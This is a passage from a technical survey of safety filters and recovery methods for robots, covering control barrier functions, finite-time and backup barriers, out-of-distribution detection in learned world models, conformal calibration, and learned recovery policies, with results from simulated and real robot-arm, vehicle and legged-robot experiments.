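where y is the size of the input's influence on h, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. A disturbance of size d can lower h′ by at most yd. If d is no larger than γ₁, the linear term cancels it completely, so the original set remains invariant and still attracts trajectories from outside. If d is larger, the quadratic term limits the damage, and the same holds for an enlarged set.

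The method also covers errors in the state estimate, because they have the same effect as small errors in the action. The designer can build the controller without knowing the size of the error, but needs to know it to work out which guarantee applies. Larger constants help up to a point, but they make the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which eventually reduces the error it can tolerate.

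Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a corridor. Its policy tried to follow a path that swung outside the walls, and they corrupted the estimate so that the vehicle always seemed further inside than it was. At an error of 0.1, the ordinary CBF failed, and the version with only the quadratic term failed less severely. Versions with both terms kept the vehicle inside up to a threshold error. But with both constants set to 2, a vehicle with an error of 0.1 stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its path.

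In another test, the system started at x = 1.3, outside its safe set of −1 to 1. An older method, the measurement-robust CBF, let the state grow without limit once the estimation error was large enough. The new controller kept the state bounded, which is a weaker result than returning it to the safe set.

When the model's parameters are wrong, a controller can bring the system into the safe set but fail to keep it there, so a first crossing isn't enough to show recovery. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) compares three controllers in a simulation that starts outside the safe set, at h = −1.35. A controller that knew the true parameters entered the set after 0.64 seconds, and an adaptive one with a safety margin entered after 0.53 seconds. Both stayed inside. A controller without the margin entered after 0.71 seconds but left again, and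 by five seconds h had fallen to −5.32.

### Returning by a deadline

An ordinary CBF guarantees only a gradual approach, which is not enough if the system must be back before something else happens. Finite-time barriers strengthen the condition outside C. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives a version that, for negative h, amounts to

h′ ≥ p|h|^q

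with p > 0 and 0 ≤ q < 1. The system then reaches the boundary within |h₀|^(1−q) / (p(1−q)) seconds, where h₀ is the starting value. For the cart at x = 2, with p = 1 and q = ½, the limit is 2.8 seconds. The required speed at the start is only 1.4, compared with 2 under the ordinary condition, but it falls more slowly as the cart gets closer.

The price is that the right-hand side becomes infinitely steep at h = 0. Close to the boundary, a tiny change of state can cause a large change of action, and the controller may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, avoid this by aiming past the boundary. They apply the ordinary condition to h − r, where r > 0 is a depth inside C, with a constant rate k. The system approaches that depth only gradually, but it crosses the boundary on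 the way. It does so by time T if

r ≥ (r − h₀)e^(−kT)

Aiming for a point inside the safe set can also keep the required speed within actuator limits. If the cart has a maximum speed of 0.5 and aims for a point 4 units inside the set, with k = 0.081, the required speed starts at 0.49 and then falls. The cart crosses the boundary after five seconds, one second later than with the fastest possible return.

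Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a circular region within six seconds while avoiding four obstacles. The robot succeeded from all ten random starting points without exceeding its speed limits. In a separate run with the older kind of finite-time barrier, the robot hit an obstacle because it approached later and had too little time left to steer away. The setup resembles the reach-avoid problem, with one barrier drawing the robot to the target and others keeping it out of the failure set. Their feasibility proof covers the conflict between the deadline and the speed limits, but not conflicts between the barriers, which they leave to future work.

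*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the designer chooses a curve from h₀ to zero for the whole recovery and makes h follow it. The paper applies this to automated vehicles in a roundabout, where a car entering a new segment often starts with too small a gap for the next merging point and has to restore the gap before it gets there. For the slow cart, the curve could be a straight line from −2 to 0 over four seconds, which takes a constant speed of 0.5. The cart could not meet a shorter deadline with any curve.

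### The difficulty of finding h

Each of these methods assumes a valid h, but the obvious candidate is often invalid. For a car approaching a wall, the obvious candidate is the distance d, which changes at rate −v. Pressing the brake does not change v instantly, so the condition places no constraint on the brake, and a fast car near the wall violates it. Control theorists say that d has relative degree two because it must be differentiated twice before the action appears.

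One remedy is to apply the condition to a combination of d and its rate of change, as in the exponential CBFs that Ames and colleagues describe. For the car, this keeps v below pd for some constant p. On the edge of that set, the car must brake at a rate of pv. If the brakes can deliver 5 metres per second squared and the top speed is 20 metres per second, p can be at most 0.25, so at top speed the car must be at least 80 metres from the wall. The car can stop in 40 metres, so the barrier is valid but excludes many safe states.

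Sometimes no α works even with unlimited inputs. Ong and colleagues give the example of an object that must stay between −1 and 1 and is controlled by a force of any strength. The standard combination fails at the midpoint, where the force has no influence on h. In their optimal-decay CBF, the quadratic program solves for a factor ω along with the action, which relaxes the condition to h′ ≥ −ωα(h). They prove that this also returns the system to C from outside if C is compact, inputs are unlimited and the input can influence h throughout the surrounding region.

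Computers can also search for h. If the dynamics are polynomial, a program can look for a polynomial h and prove the required inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the program has to hold some fixed while it solves for the rest, then switch the two groups. Ames and colleagues cite the use of this method for lane keeping and cruise control. Other researchers train a neural network to represent h.

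### Barriers from reachability values and backup policies

Reachability analysis supplies another candidate for h, the safety value V. For the braking car, V = d − v²/(2b), where b is the maximum deceleration. V depends on speed, so braking affects it immediately. With b = 5 and α(h) = h, the condition requires a car travelling at 20 metres per second to apply no braking at 60 metres from the wall, half braking at 50 and full braking at 40. The reachability filter described earlier would do nothing until 40 metres and then brake fully.

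Outside the safe set, this barrier cannot bring the car back. A negative V means that no action can prevent the crash, and even full braking only holds V constant, whereas the condition requires it to rise. A designer who wants the car to be able to return, as well as stay safe, must choose a smaller C that keeps some braking power in reserve. Suppose h is calculated using a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, although the brakes can deliver 5. At 20 metres per second, C then begins 50 metres from the wall. If the car is 45 metres away at that speed, h is −5, and full braking initially raises it at 5 metres per second, which just satisfies the condition. The car is back in C after about 1.2 seconds.

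V takes a lot of computation for large systems, so Ames and colleagues also describe a barrier that needs less. It relies on one fixed evasive manoeuvre, as the F-16 system does. The barrier h(x) is the smallest margin along the path the system would follow from x during that manoeuvre. For the car, h equals V because full braking is the best manoeuvre.

Backup CBFs use a finite prediction to decide whether a state is safe. The designer supplies a backup policy and a small set of states where that policy can keep the system forever. For this set, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) suggests a region around a resting point that a simple feedback controller can stabilise. At each moment, the filter simulates the next few seconds under the backup policy. The current state counts as safe if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the small set. This method respects actuator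 limits because the backup policy does. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends it to systems that must estimate their state.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call the resulting set the recoverable set of the backup policy. If the small set lies within the trained region, this recoverable set contains the states from which this one policy can safely bring the agent back, and so forms part of the full recoverable set. The filter does not have to carry out the return. It solves a quadratic program to find the action closest to the original policy's that keeps a safe return possible.

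This can make the filter too cautious, because it restricts the original policy based on what the backup policy would do from a state, even when the original policy would be safe there. Kim and colleagues compared this filter with two others that switch between the policies. Model predictive shielding lets the original policy take one more step if the backup would still work afterwards. A filter called gatekeeper searches for the longest time the original policy can run before switching to the backup. In one simulated task, a robot had to get down a corridor that a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through, and it could take refuge in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove past a vehicle in the next lane. The table gives averages over five trials.

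| Filter | Original policy in control, corridor | Robot reached its goal | Original policy in control, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never finished. Gatekeeper let it leave once a later retreat was possible. On the highway, the first two filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. All three filters depend on the prediction model and the quality of the backup policy, since a poor backup policy can rescue the system from fewer states.

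## Can a safe set learned from data be trusted outside the data?

A safe set computed from a learned model is reliable where the model had data. A perturbation that pushes the agent out of distribution takes it to states where the model had little or no data, so the safe set is least reliable when the agent needs it to recover. The errors also tend to be optimistic, because the safety value takes a maximum over actions. Suppose all ten available actions lead to failure, with a true value of −1, and the model's estimate of each is independently off by 2 in a random direction. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one action looks safe, and the maximum will select that action's estimate.

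### Detecting that an agent has left the data

The most direct test estimates the density of training data around the current state, as Reichlin and colleagues do, and raises an alarm when the density is low. Density is hard to estimate for camera images, so many detectors instead measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from observations.

In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user gives the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and a filter uses embeddings to keep the robot's own situation sufficiently unlike it. The raw embeddings did not match people's idea of similarity well enough, so the researchers trained another network to correct them. A detector built on embedding distances has the same weakness, because the distances depend on what the network learned to represent.

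An early use of language models for this task was a two-stage monitor by Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. The fast stage checked a language model's embeddings for anomalies. If it detected one, a generative model in the slow stage assessed whether the robot needed a fallback plan. The robot's controller kept the fallback plans feasible during the slow stage, so that the result would still arrive in time.

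Another approach is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. They tend to agree where the data settle the answer and to differ elsewhere. But predictions can also be uncertain because the outcome really is random, as when a dropped tomato bounces, and more data would not change that. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, isolate the uncertainty that comes from missing data with the score

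u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Each prediction is a probability distribution over the next state, and H is its entropy, which measures its spread. Suppose two networks make one-dimensional predictions centred 1 apart. If each predicts random variation of about 0.1, u is 0.69, the maximum for two networks. If each predicts variation of about 1, the distributions largely overlap and u is only 0.12.

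Seo and colleagues compared detectors on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training runs never entered the failure set, so a filter could avoid it only by detecting that it was unfamiliar. The car stayed safe in 96.7% of runs with the ensemble score, 76.9% with a density estimate over states and actions, and 64% with a density estimate over states alone. The states-only estimate did worst because a learned model given an unfamiliar action often predicts a familiar next state, which a detector that examines only the predicted state does not flag.

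### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets a score's threshold using data held out of training. In one task, Seo and colleagues held out 100 runs. They computed u at every step of each run and took the run's 95th percentile, then used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its 95th percentile is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 5 in 101.

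This argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution. But it bounds only false alarms on familiar runs, not how many unfamiliar states the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee. Bounding the misses would require a sample of the unfamiliar states the agent will meet, which nobody has in advance.

The threshold still matters a great deal. In the car example, the calibrated filter accepted about 5% of unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it accepted 56%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of safe states that the filter rejected from 7% to 15%.

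### Keeping the agent where the data are

Detecting unfamiliar states doesn't keep the agent out of them. Choosing the most familiar action at every step doesn't either, because a familiar action can lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by combining data density with the system's dynamics. The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to show that a controller keeps a system near a stable point.

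The idea fits the Bellman equation for safety, with density in place of the margin:

G(s, a) = min{ p(s, a), max over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

Here p(s, a) is the density of the training data at state s and action a, and s′ is the next state. G is the lowest density the agent will pass through if it takes action a now and then follows the best-covered route. Suppose one action has a density of 0.8 but leads to states where the highest available density is 0.01, while another has a density of 0.3 and leads to states where an action with a density of 0.3 is always available. A density model ranks the first action higher, but G is 0.01 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If G is at least c for the chosen action, some action in the next state also has G of at least c, so a controller can keep the density at or above c forever.

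The guarantee assumes that G is correct, but a program must learn G from the same limited data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that learning G can also suffer from distribution shift, and they analyse the effect. Since familiar states can be dangerous, designers who use this approach for safety have to restrict the data to safe runs.

G is also limited as a guide to recovery because it can never exceed the density at the current state and action. If the agent is pushed into a region of density 0.001, G is at most 0.001 whatever the agent does next. An action that leads back to familiar states can therefore score the same as one that leaves the agent where it is. Recovery requires a different objective, such as the reach-avoid value W, or a policy that moves towards higher density.

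### Reachability inside a world model

Reachability analysis normally needs a state and a failure set that an engineer can write down, but some failures, such as sweets spilling out of an open bag, have no good equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore runs the analysis inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. An encoder compresses camera images into a latent state z, and a transition model predicts the next latent state.

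The margin comes from a classifier trained on images that people have labelled as failures or not. Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted Bellman equation for safety on sequences that the world model predicts, so the robot can learn without further accidents. In the car experiment, each predicted sequence started from a real observation and lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from the data. The resulting latent safety filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would produce, and switches to a learned fallback policy if the safety value there is too low.

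On a simulated car, a filter that worked from images was almost as good as one that received the true position. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 cases and the other filter in 246. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative when the red blocks began to tip at step 14, and they finished falling at step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced topplings from 36% to 20% and raised safe completions from 64% to 80%.

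Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 runs of random actions, 150 careful pickups and 150 spills. A policy that had learned a bad grip spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs it spilled only one. The filter did not interfere with a policy that already had a good grip.

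The same filter prevented spills when the bag was green or purple, or when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the fallback policy took over before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old one, but the transition model had not been trained on how they move. If so, the filter could handle a change in observations but not in dynamics.

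### Treating ignorance as failure

A world model can also fail to predict a danger that is missing from its training data. Seo and colleagues trained one on images of a car that never entered a forbidden region, then had it predict what would happen if the car drove in. In the predicted images, the car jumped to a safe place. Reachability analysis based on such predictions classifies approaching the region as safe.

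Their remedy is to count high uncertainty as a failure. The margin becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the ensemble score, ε the calibrated threshold and κ a positive constant. Since the margin is negative whenever u exceeds ε, the analysis also finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar territory. In a test with few examples near the obstacle, this reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter accepted from 30% to 5%. From 181 safe starting states in which the car faced the obstacle, the learned fallback policy kept it safe in 82%, up from 63%.

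Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| With the ensemble's total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
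| With the ensemble score u | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The variance-based filter failed slightly less often than the one using u, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Unlike u, variance does not separate randomness from ignorance, so the filter intervened more often. Seo and colleagues also used a real robot to replay 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. Fewer replays ended in collapse with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the ordinary latent filter.

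This design aims to keep the robot inside the trained region. It assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance, such as a shove, occurs. Once the robot is outside the region, every state counts as a failure, and the value gives little guidance on how to return. Seo and colleagues therefore make the robot stop and ask for human help if even the fallback action has an uncertainty above the threshold. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour, but it halted when the images differed more drastically from the training data.

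### Why a latent safety value makes a poor barrier

Latent filters that switch between two policies can keep a robot safe by stopping it from doing its job. A control barrier function would correct actions more gently, and reachability values can in theory serve as barriers. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, show why the usual latent values are unsuitable. In discrete time, a barrier B requires an action for which

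B(s′) ≥ kB(s)

with k at least 0 and less than 1. With k = 0.85, the robot may give up at most 15% of its remaining safety value in a step. To apply this, the filter must be able to tell which of many similar actions costs more safety.

A classifier makes that difficult. Its output is close to one constant for almost every safe state and close to another for almost every failure, with a jump in between. The safety value inherits this shape, so nearly every action looks equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound on how steep the value can be:

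L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

L_V and L_l are the greatest slopes of the value and the margin, γ is the discount factor, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. The bound requires γL_f to be less than 1. Under this condition, a gently sloping margin guarantees a gently sloping value. The bound doesn't prove that a steep margin always produces a steep value, and the evidence for that is experimental. The condition is also restrictive because, with γ = 0.99, it excludes any system in which a single step can increase the distance between two states by more than about 1%.

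The other problem is that reinforcement learning estimates the value mostly from actions that the fallback policy takes. A barrier filter has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy, such as dragging a bag along a table, which the fallback policy may never try.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues corrected the margin by penalising steep slopes during training, which required no extra labels. To correct the value, they mixed equal numbers of runs from the fallback policy and a task policy. In a simulation with two obstacles, the task policy alone was safe in 41% of runs. Adding either a switching filter or the new barrier raised the safety rate to 100%, but the barrier's average correction was 45% smaller than the filter's. In a separate test on the real arm, a barrier trained without the mixed runs produced erratic actions and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

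The clearest comparison was the Skittles task, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of trials and its success rate stayed at 38%. A barrier without the slope penalty gave the same results as the switching filter. The full method also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

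From one starting position, however, 60% of trials still stalled. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues note that the filter sometimes pushed the robot into states that the task policy's demonstrations had not covered. The robot was safe there, but its policy could not continue the task. The latent barrier is also not guaranteed to bring the system back from outside the safe set. Its theory imposes the barrier condition only inside the set, which keeps the system there, whereas ordinary barriers also attract the system from outside.

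### When every network makes the same mistake

The uncertainty-aware filter relies on the ensemble disagreeing when a prediction is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) give a simple counterexample. They trained a world model on a car that always moved at the same speed, then added a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The images looked familiar, and all the networks had learned the old speed, so they agreed on the wrong prediction. The ensemble score was no higher inside the patch than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

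They tested an adaptive filter on the same car. The filter, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), is designed to raise its switching threshold after overestimating safety. After each action, it compares the safety value it had predicted with an updated estimate based on the new observation. But both estimates rely on a value learned from the same wrong world model. On the slippery patch, the two estimates stayed consistent for several steps, so the threshold did not rise in time and the car crashed.

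Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that ball. When the car reached the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

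A simulated task, in which an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, also included delayed images and wrong time steps. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled because the filter kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had more failures but the highest success rate. It does not treat unfamiliar states as forbidden, so the fallback policy can pull the arm away from the vase and hand control back. Some runs still went unfinished because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an interruption.

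On a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, both filters coped well with a sudden jerk, which the ensemble flagged as unfamiliar. When camera images were delayed, the best competing filter rescued only half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's. Their method takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. It also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, which is too late if the first bad step is irreversible.

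### What the adaptive guarantee covers

Huriot and colleagues and Cao and Bansal both use adaptive conformal inference, which extends conformal calibration to data that change over time. At each step the method predicts a range for an error, and a miss occurs when the actual error falls outside it. The method adjusts a working miss rate by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − mₜ)

where α is the target miss rate, λ the step size, and mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ gives a wider range. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the values used in both papers' experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a correct range raises it by 0.01. Four correct ranges thus balance one miss, which holds the long-run miss rate at 20%. If αₜ falls to zero, the range becomes infinite and another miss is impossible. This is why the result holds for any sequence of data, however the world changes.

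After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

At the values above, this bound is 0.017 after 1,000 steps but 0.17 after 100. The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so misses can cluster. Starting from αₜ = 0.2, up to five misses can occur in a row before the range becomes infinite, and a single miss may be enough to cause a collision.

In the method of Huriot and colleagues, a miss means that the learned safety value was lower than predicted by more than the current allowance. This also differs from what a user cares about, such as collisions. They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps. The car spent 140 steps in states that the learned value classed as unsafe when the threshold was fixed, and 20 with the most cautious adaptive version. It reached an average of 5.92 goals without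 a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and 0.80 with the most cautious adaptive version. Because the same network ran the filter and classified states as unsafe, these figures do not show how many collisions the method prevented.

Cao and Bansal give a guarantee closer to the real world, a bound on how often the true latent state falls outside the ball. They cap the ball's radius to keep the filter from considering meaningless latent states, which weakens the bound. At their simulation settings, the theorem gives at least a 95% chance that the ball misses the true state in no more than 47 of 100 steps. Even if the ball always contained the true state, safety would not be guaranteed, because the value function that the filter minimises over the ball may be wrong. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's own interventions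 can break this assumption.

### Facts the latent state does not hold

All these filters depend on what information the encoder keeps. If it gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, a filter that relies on that state cannot distinguish them, so it must either accept the danger or refuse safe actions too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazardous action must refuse at least that share of the safe ones.

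One test used a maze where a planner steered a ball past a block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. With the world model's latent state, the overlap was 96–97%. A check of whether that latent state included the block at all used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

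Mootz and colleagues compared this design with two others, one that added safety labels to the world model's training and one that used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards. The filters used trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap alone would suggest.

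| Source of the latent state | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2% target while accepting more than 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The target is an average over all hazards, and most hazards involved walls, whose effect the filter could predict from the ball's position and speed. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would not have noticed that the filter could not detect the block.

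With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Collisions with walls fell from 37% to 6% of runs, and collisions with the block from 11% to 1%. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest that a latent state that works for planning may not be good enough for safety.

A separate encoder can recover only what the sensors record. In the Skittles task, for example, the cameras could not show where the sweets were inside the bag. Mootz and colleagues cite work by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) in which a latent safety filter failed because its latent state lacked safety-relevant information. Adaptive methods cannot correct this in advance either, because if neither the predicted nor the observed latent state contains the block, the two can match perfectly until the ball hits it.

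## How well do learned recovery policies return robots to familiar states?

A safety filter can keep a robot safe but leave it stalled in a state where its task policy cannot continue. A recovery policy is a separate policy used only to return the robot to states where the task policy can continue. Some recovery policies are trained to leave dangerous states, and others to leave unfamiliar ones.

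### Handing over control when the risk is high

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies together. The task policy pursues the task reward and takes no account of safety. The recovery policy only tries to avoid violating a constraint, such as hitting a wall. A third network, the risk critic, determines which of them acts. It estimates

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

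where c is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor, and E is the average over possible next states s′ and next actions a′. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the present pair of policies will ever violate a constraint after action a. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If its Q exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

Here too, discounting makes distant dangers count for less. A crash that is certain to happen in n steps has a Q of γⁿ, so with γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over only five steps before the crash.

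The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Both then keep learning, along with the task policy, while the robot practises its task. When the recovery policy overrides an action, the program stores the outcome as if the action proposed by the task policy had caused it, so the task policy learns that this action leads to a retreat. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

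Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes during training by its violations, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a real surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored three times higher, but it was compared with only two alternatives, with three training runs per method. Most of the advantage came from fewer violations, since the older methods often completed about as many tasks.

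In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not get the robot to safety. When the robot had to pull a block from among others without toppling them, a recovery policy that planned with a learned dynamics model worked much better than one that used a network to choose actions directly.

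A risk critic can also be wrong in states that its data did not cover. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore trains a critic to estimate both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over when the risk is high or the evidence is limited. In two simulated tasks and a real one, plugging in a USB connector, this reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with recovery-based learning. The recovery policy learns from human demonstrations that start close to failure, and it is rewarded for low predicted risk, not for returning to familiar states.

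Tests can also overstate how well recovery policies work. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes recovery policies for two four-legged robots. The policies were trained from random postures meant to imitate the failures of a robot still learning its task. The test postures were also random, but the robots always started face up, whereas a robot that is still learning can also end up face down.

### Moving towards the training data

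The density estimate of Reichlin and colleagues can detect that a robot has left its training data, and its slope also shows which way to go back. To turn that slope into an action, they trained an encoder E on images of a moving robot arm so that

E(s′) = E(s) + a

where a is the displacement that takes the gripper from state s to state s′. The latent state z = E(s) then works like a set of coordinates for the gripper, and any direction in latent space is also a movement the arm can make. The robot's action is a weighted average of the cloned policy π and a step uphill on the density ρ:

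action = w · π(s) + (1 − w) · η∇ρ(z)

The weight w is the density rescaled to between 0 and 1, and η sets the step size. The robot mostly follows the cloned policy in familiar states and the recovery step elsewhere.

One experiment used a real robot arm that had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one, after 120 demonstrations. One variant shifted the recorded actions by one time step to imitate a camera delay. Another moved the gripper in a random direction before the robot began. In a separate task, the arm had to push the cylinder to its target.

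| Test | Cloned policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25% | 55% |
| Demonstrations with shifted actions | 0% | 50% |
| Gripper displaced at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Pushing | 20% | 25% |

The displacement test is the most direct evidence of recovery, because the cylinder was placed where the cloned policy could normally complete the task. With recovery, the robot grasped it every time. The gain in pushing was one run in twenty.

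The formula has no term for failure, so the recovery step goes straight uphill even if a glass of water is in the way. The latent state also cannot represent the glass, because the encoder learned to ignore objects and track only the gripper. The reach-avoid value W would account for such obstacles, but it needs a failure margin and either a model or experience of what happens on the way.

The uphill step also shrinks with distance. If the density is a single bell curve, its slope is steepest one standard deviation from the centre. At five standard deviations the slope is about 30,000 times smaller, so a robot that far out would hardly move. The slope of the logarithm of the density avoids this problem because it grows with distance.

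In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) train the task policy itself to prefer returning to familiar states. The policy learns from recorded data to favour actions that lead immediately to states closer to the recorded ones, as well as actions with a high long-term reward.

### Practising the return

A displaced gripper only has to move back, but a walking robot that lands on its back needs a skill that its training never included. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reports how ordinary policies performed when simulated robots trained to run were started in postures they had not encountered before. The average total reward fell from 5,555 to about 1 for a four-legged robot, and from 4,070 to 576 for a two-legged one.

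Their remedy is to train the robot again from the unfamiliar state, with a reward for getting closer to familiar ones. The program runs part of the policy network several times, each time with different randomly chosen units switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. After rescaling, this gives an uncertainty distance d, near 0 in familiar states and near 1 far from them. While the robot is in unfamiliar territory, its reward for reaching state s′ is −λd(s′), with λ a constant. Once it is back, it receives the ordinary task reward. To keep the robot from forgetting how to run, training adds the penalty

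(1 − d) · KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

where KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The penalty is strong in familiar states and weak where the robot has to learn something new.

In *LaMOuR*, Kim, Seo and Kim (2025) found that SeRO worked for the four robots its designers had tested it on, but failed in two harder cases, a humanoid lying on the floor and a two-armed robot that had to push a fallen chair. They attribute the failures to poorer uncertainty estimates in more complex environments. Their own method, LaMOuR, does not use these estimates. Instead, a vision-language model, GPT-4o, describes a picture of the situation, works out what the robot should do, and writes two short programs, one that rewards progress towards recovery and one that checks whether the robot can resume its task.

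For the chair, the reward rises as the robot's arms approach it and as the chair's tilt decreases. The retrained robot pushed the chair to its goal in 79.8% of runs that began with the chair lying on the floor, compared with 82% for the original policy when the chair began upright. LaMOuR also succeeded with the humanoid, and it learned faster than SeRO in three of the four simpler cases.

The quality of the reward depended on how the researchers prompted the model. When they left out the step in which the model reasons about the recovery, the program also rewarded moving the chair towards the goal, so the robot could have earned reward by pushing the chair along the floor. When they left out an example of a reward written in stages, the program rewarded only the chair's tilt, so the robot would have had to find the chair by chance before earning any reward.

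Both methods extend the trained region after an accident, but they do not help a robot during its first one. Retraining took one million steps for the simpler robots, two million for the chair and four million for the humanoid, and each attempt started again from the bad state. This is practical in a simulator, but with a real robot someone would have to recreate the bad state before each attempt, for example by knocking the chair over again. LaMOuR also assumes the robot has already detected that it is in an unfamiliar state, and SeRO's reward, like the density slope, contains no penalty for failures on the way back.

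### Fallback plans for new dangers

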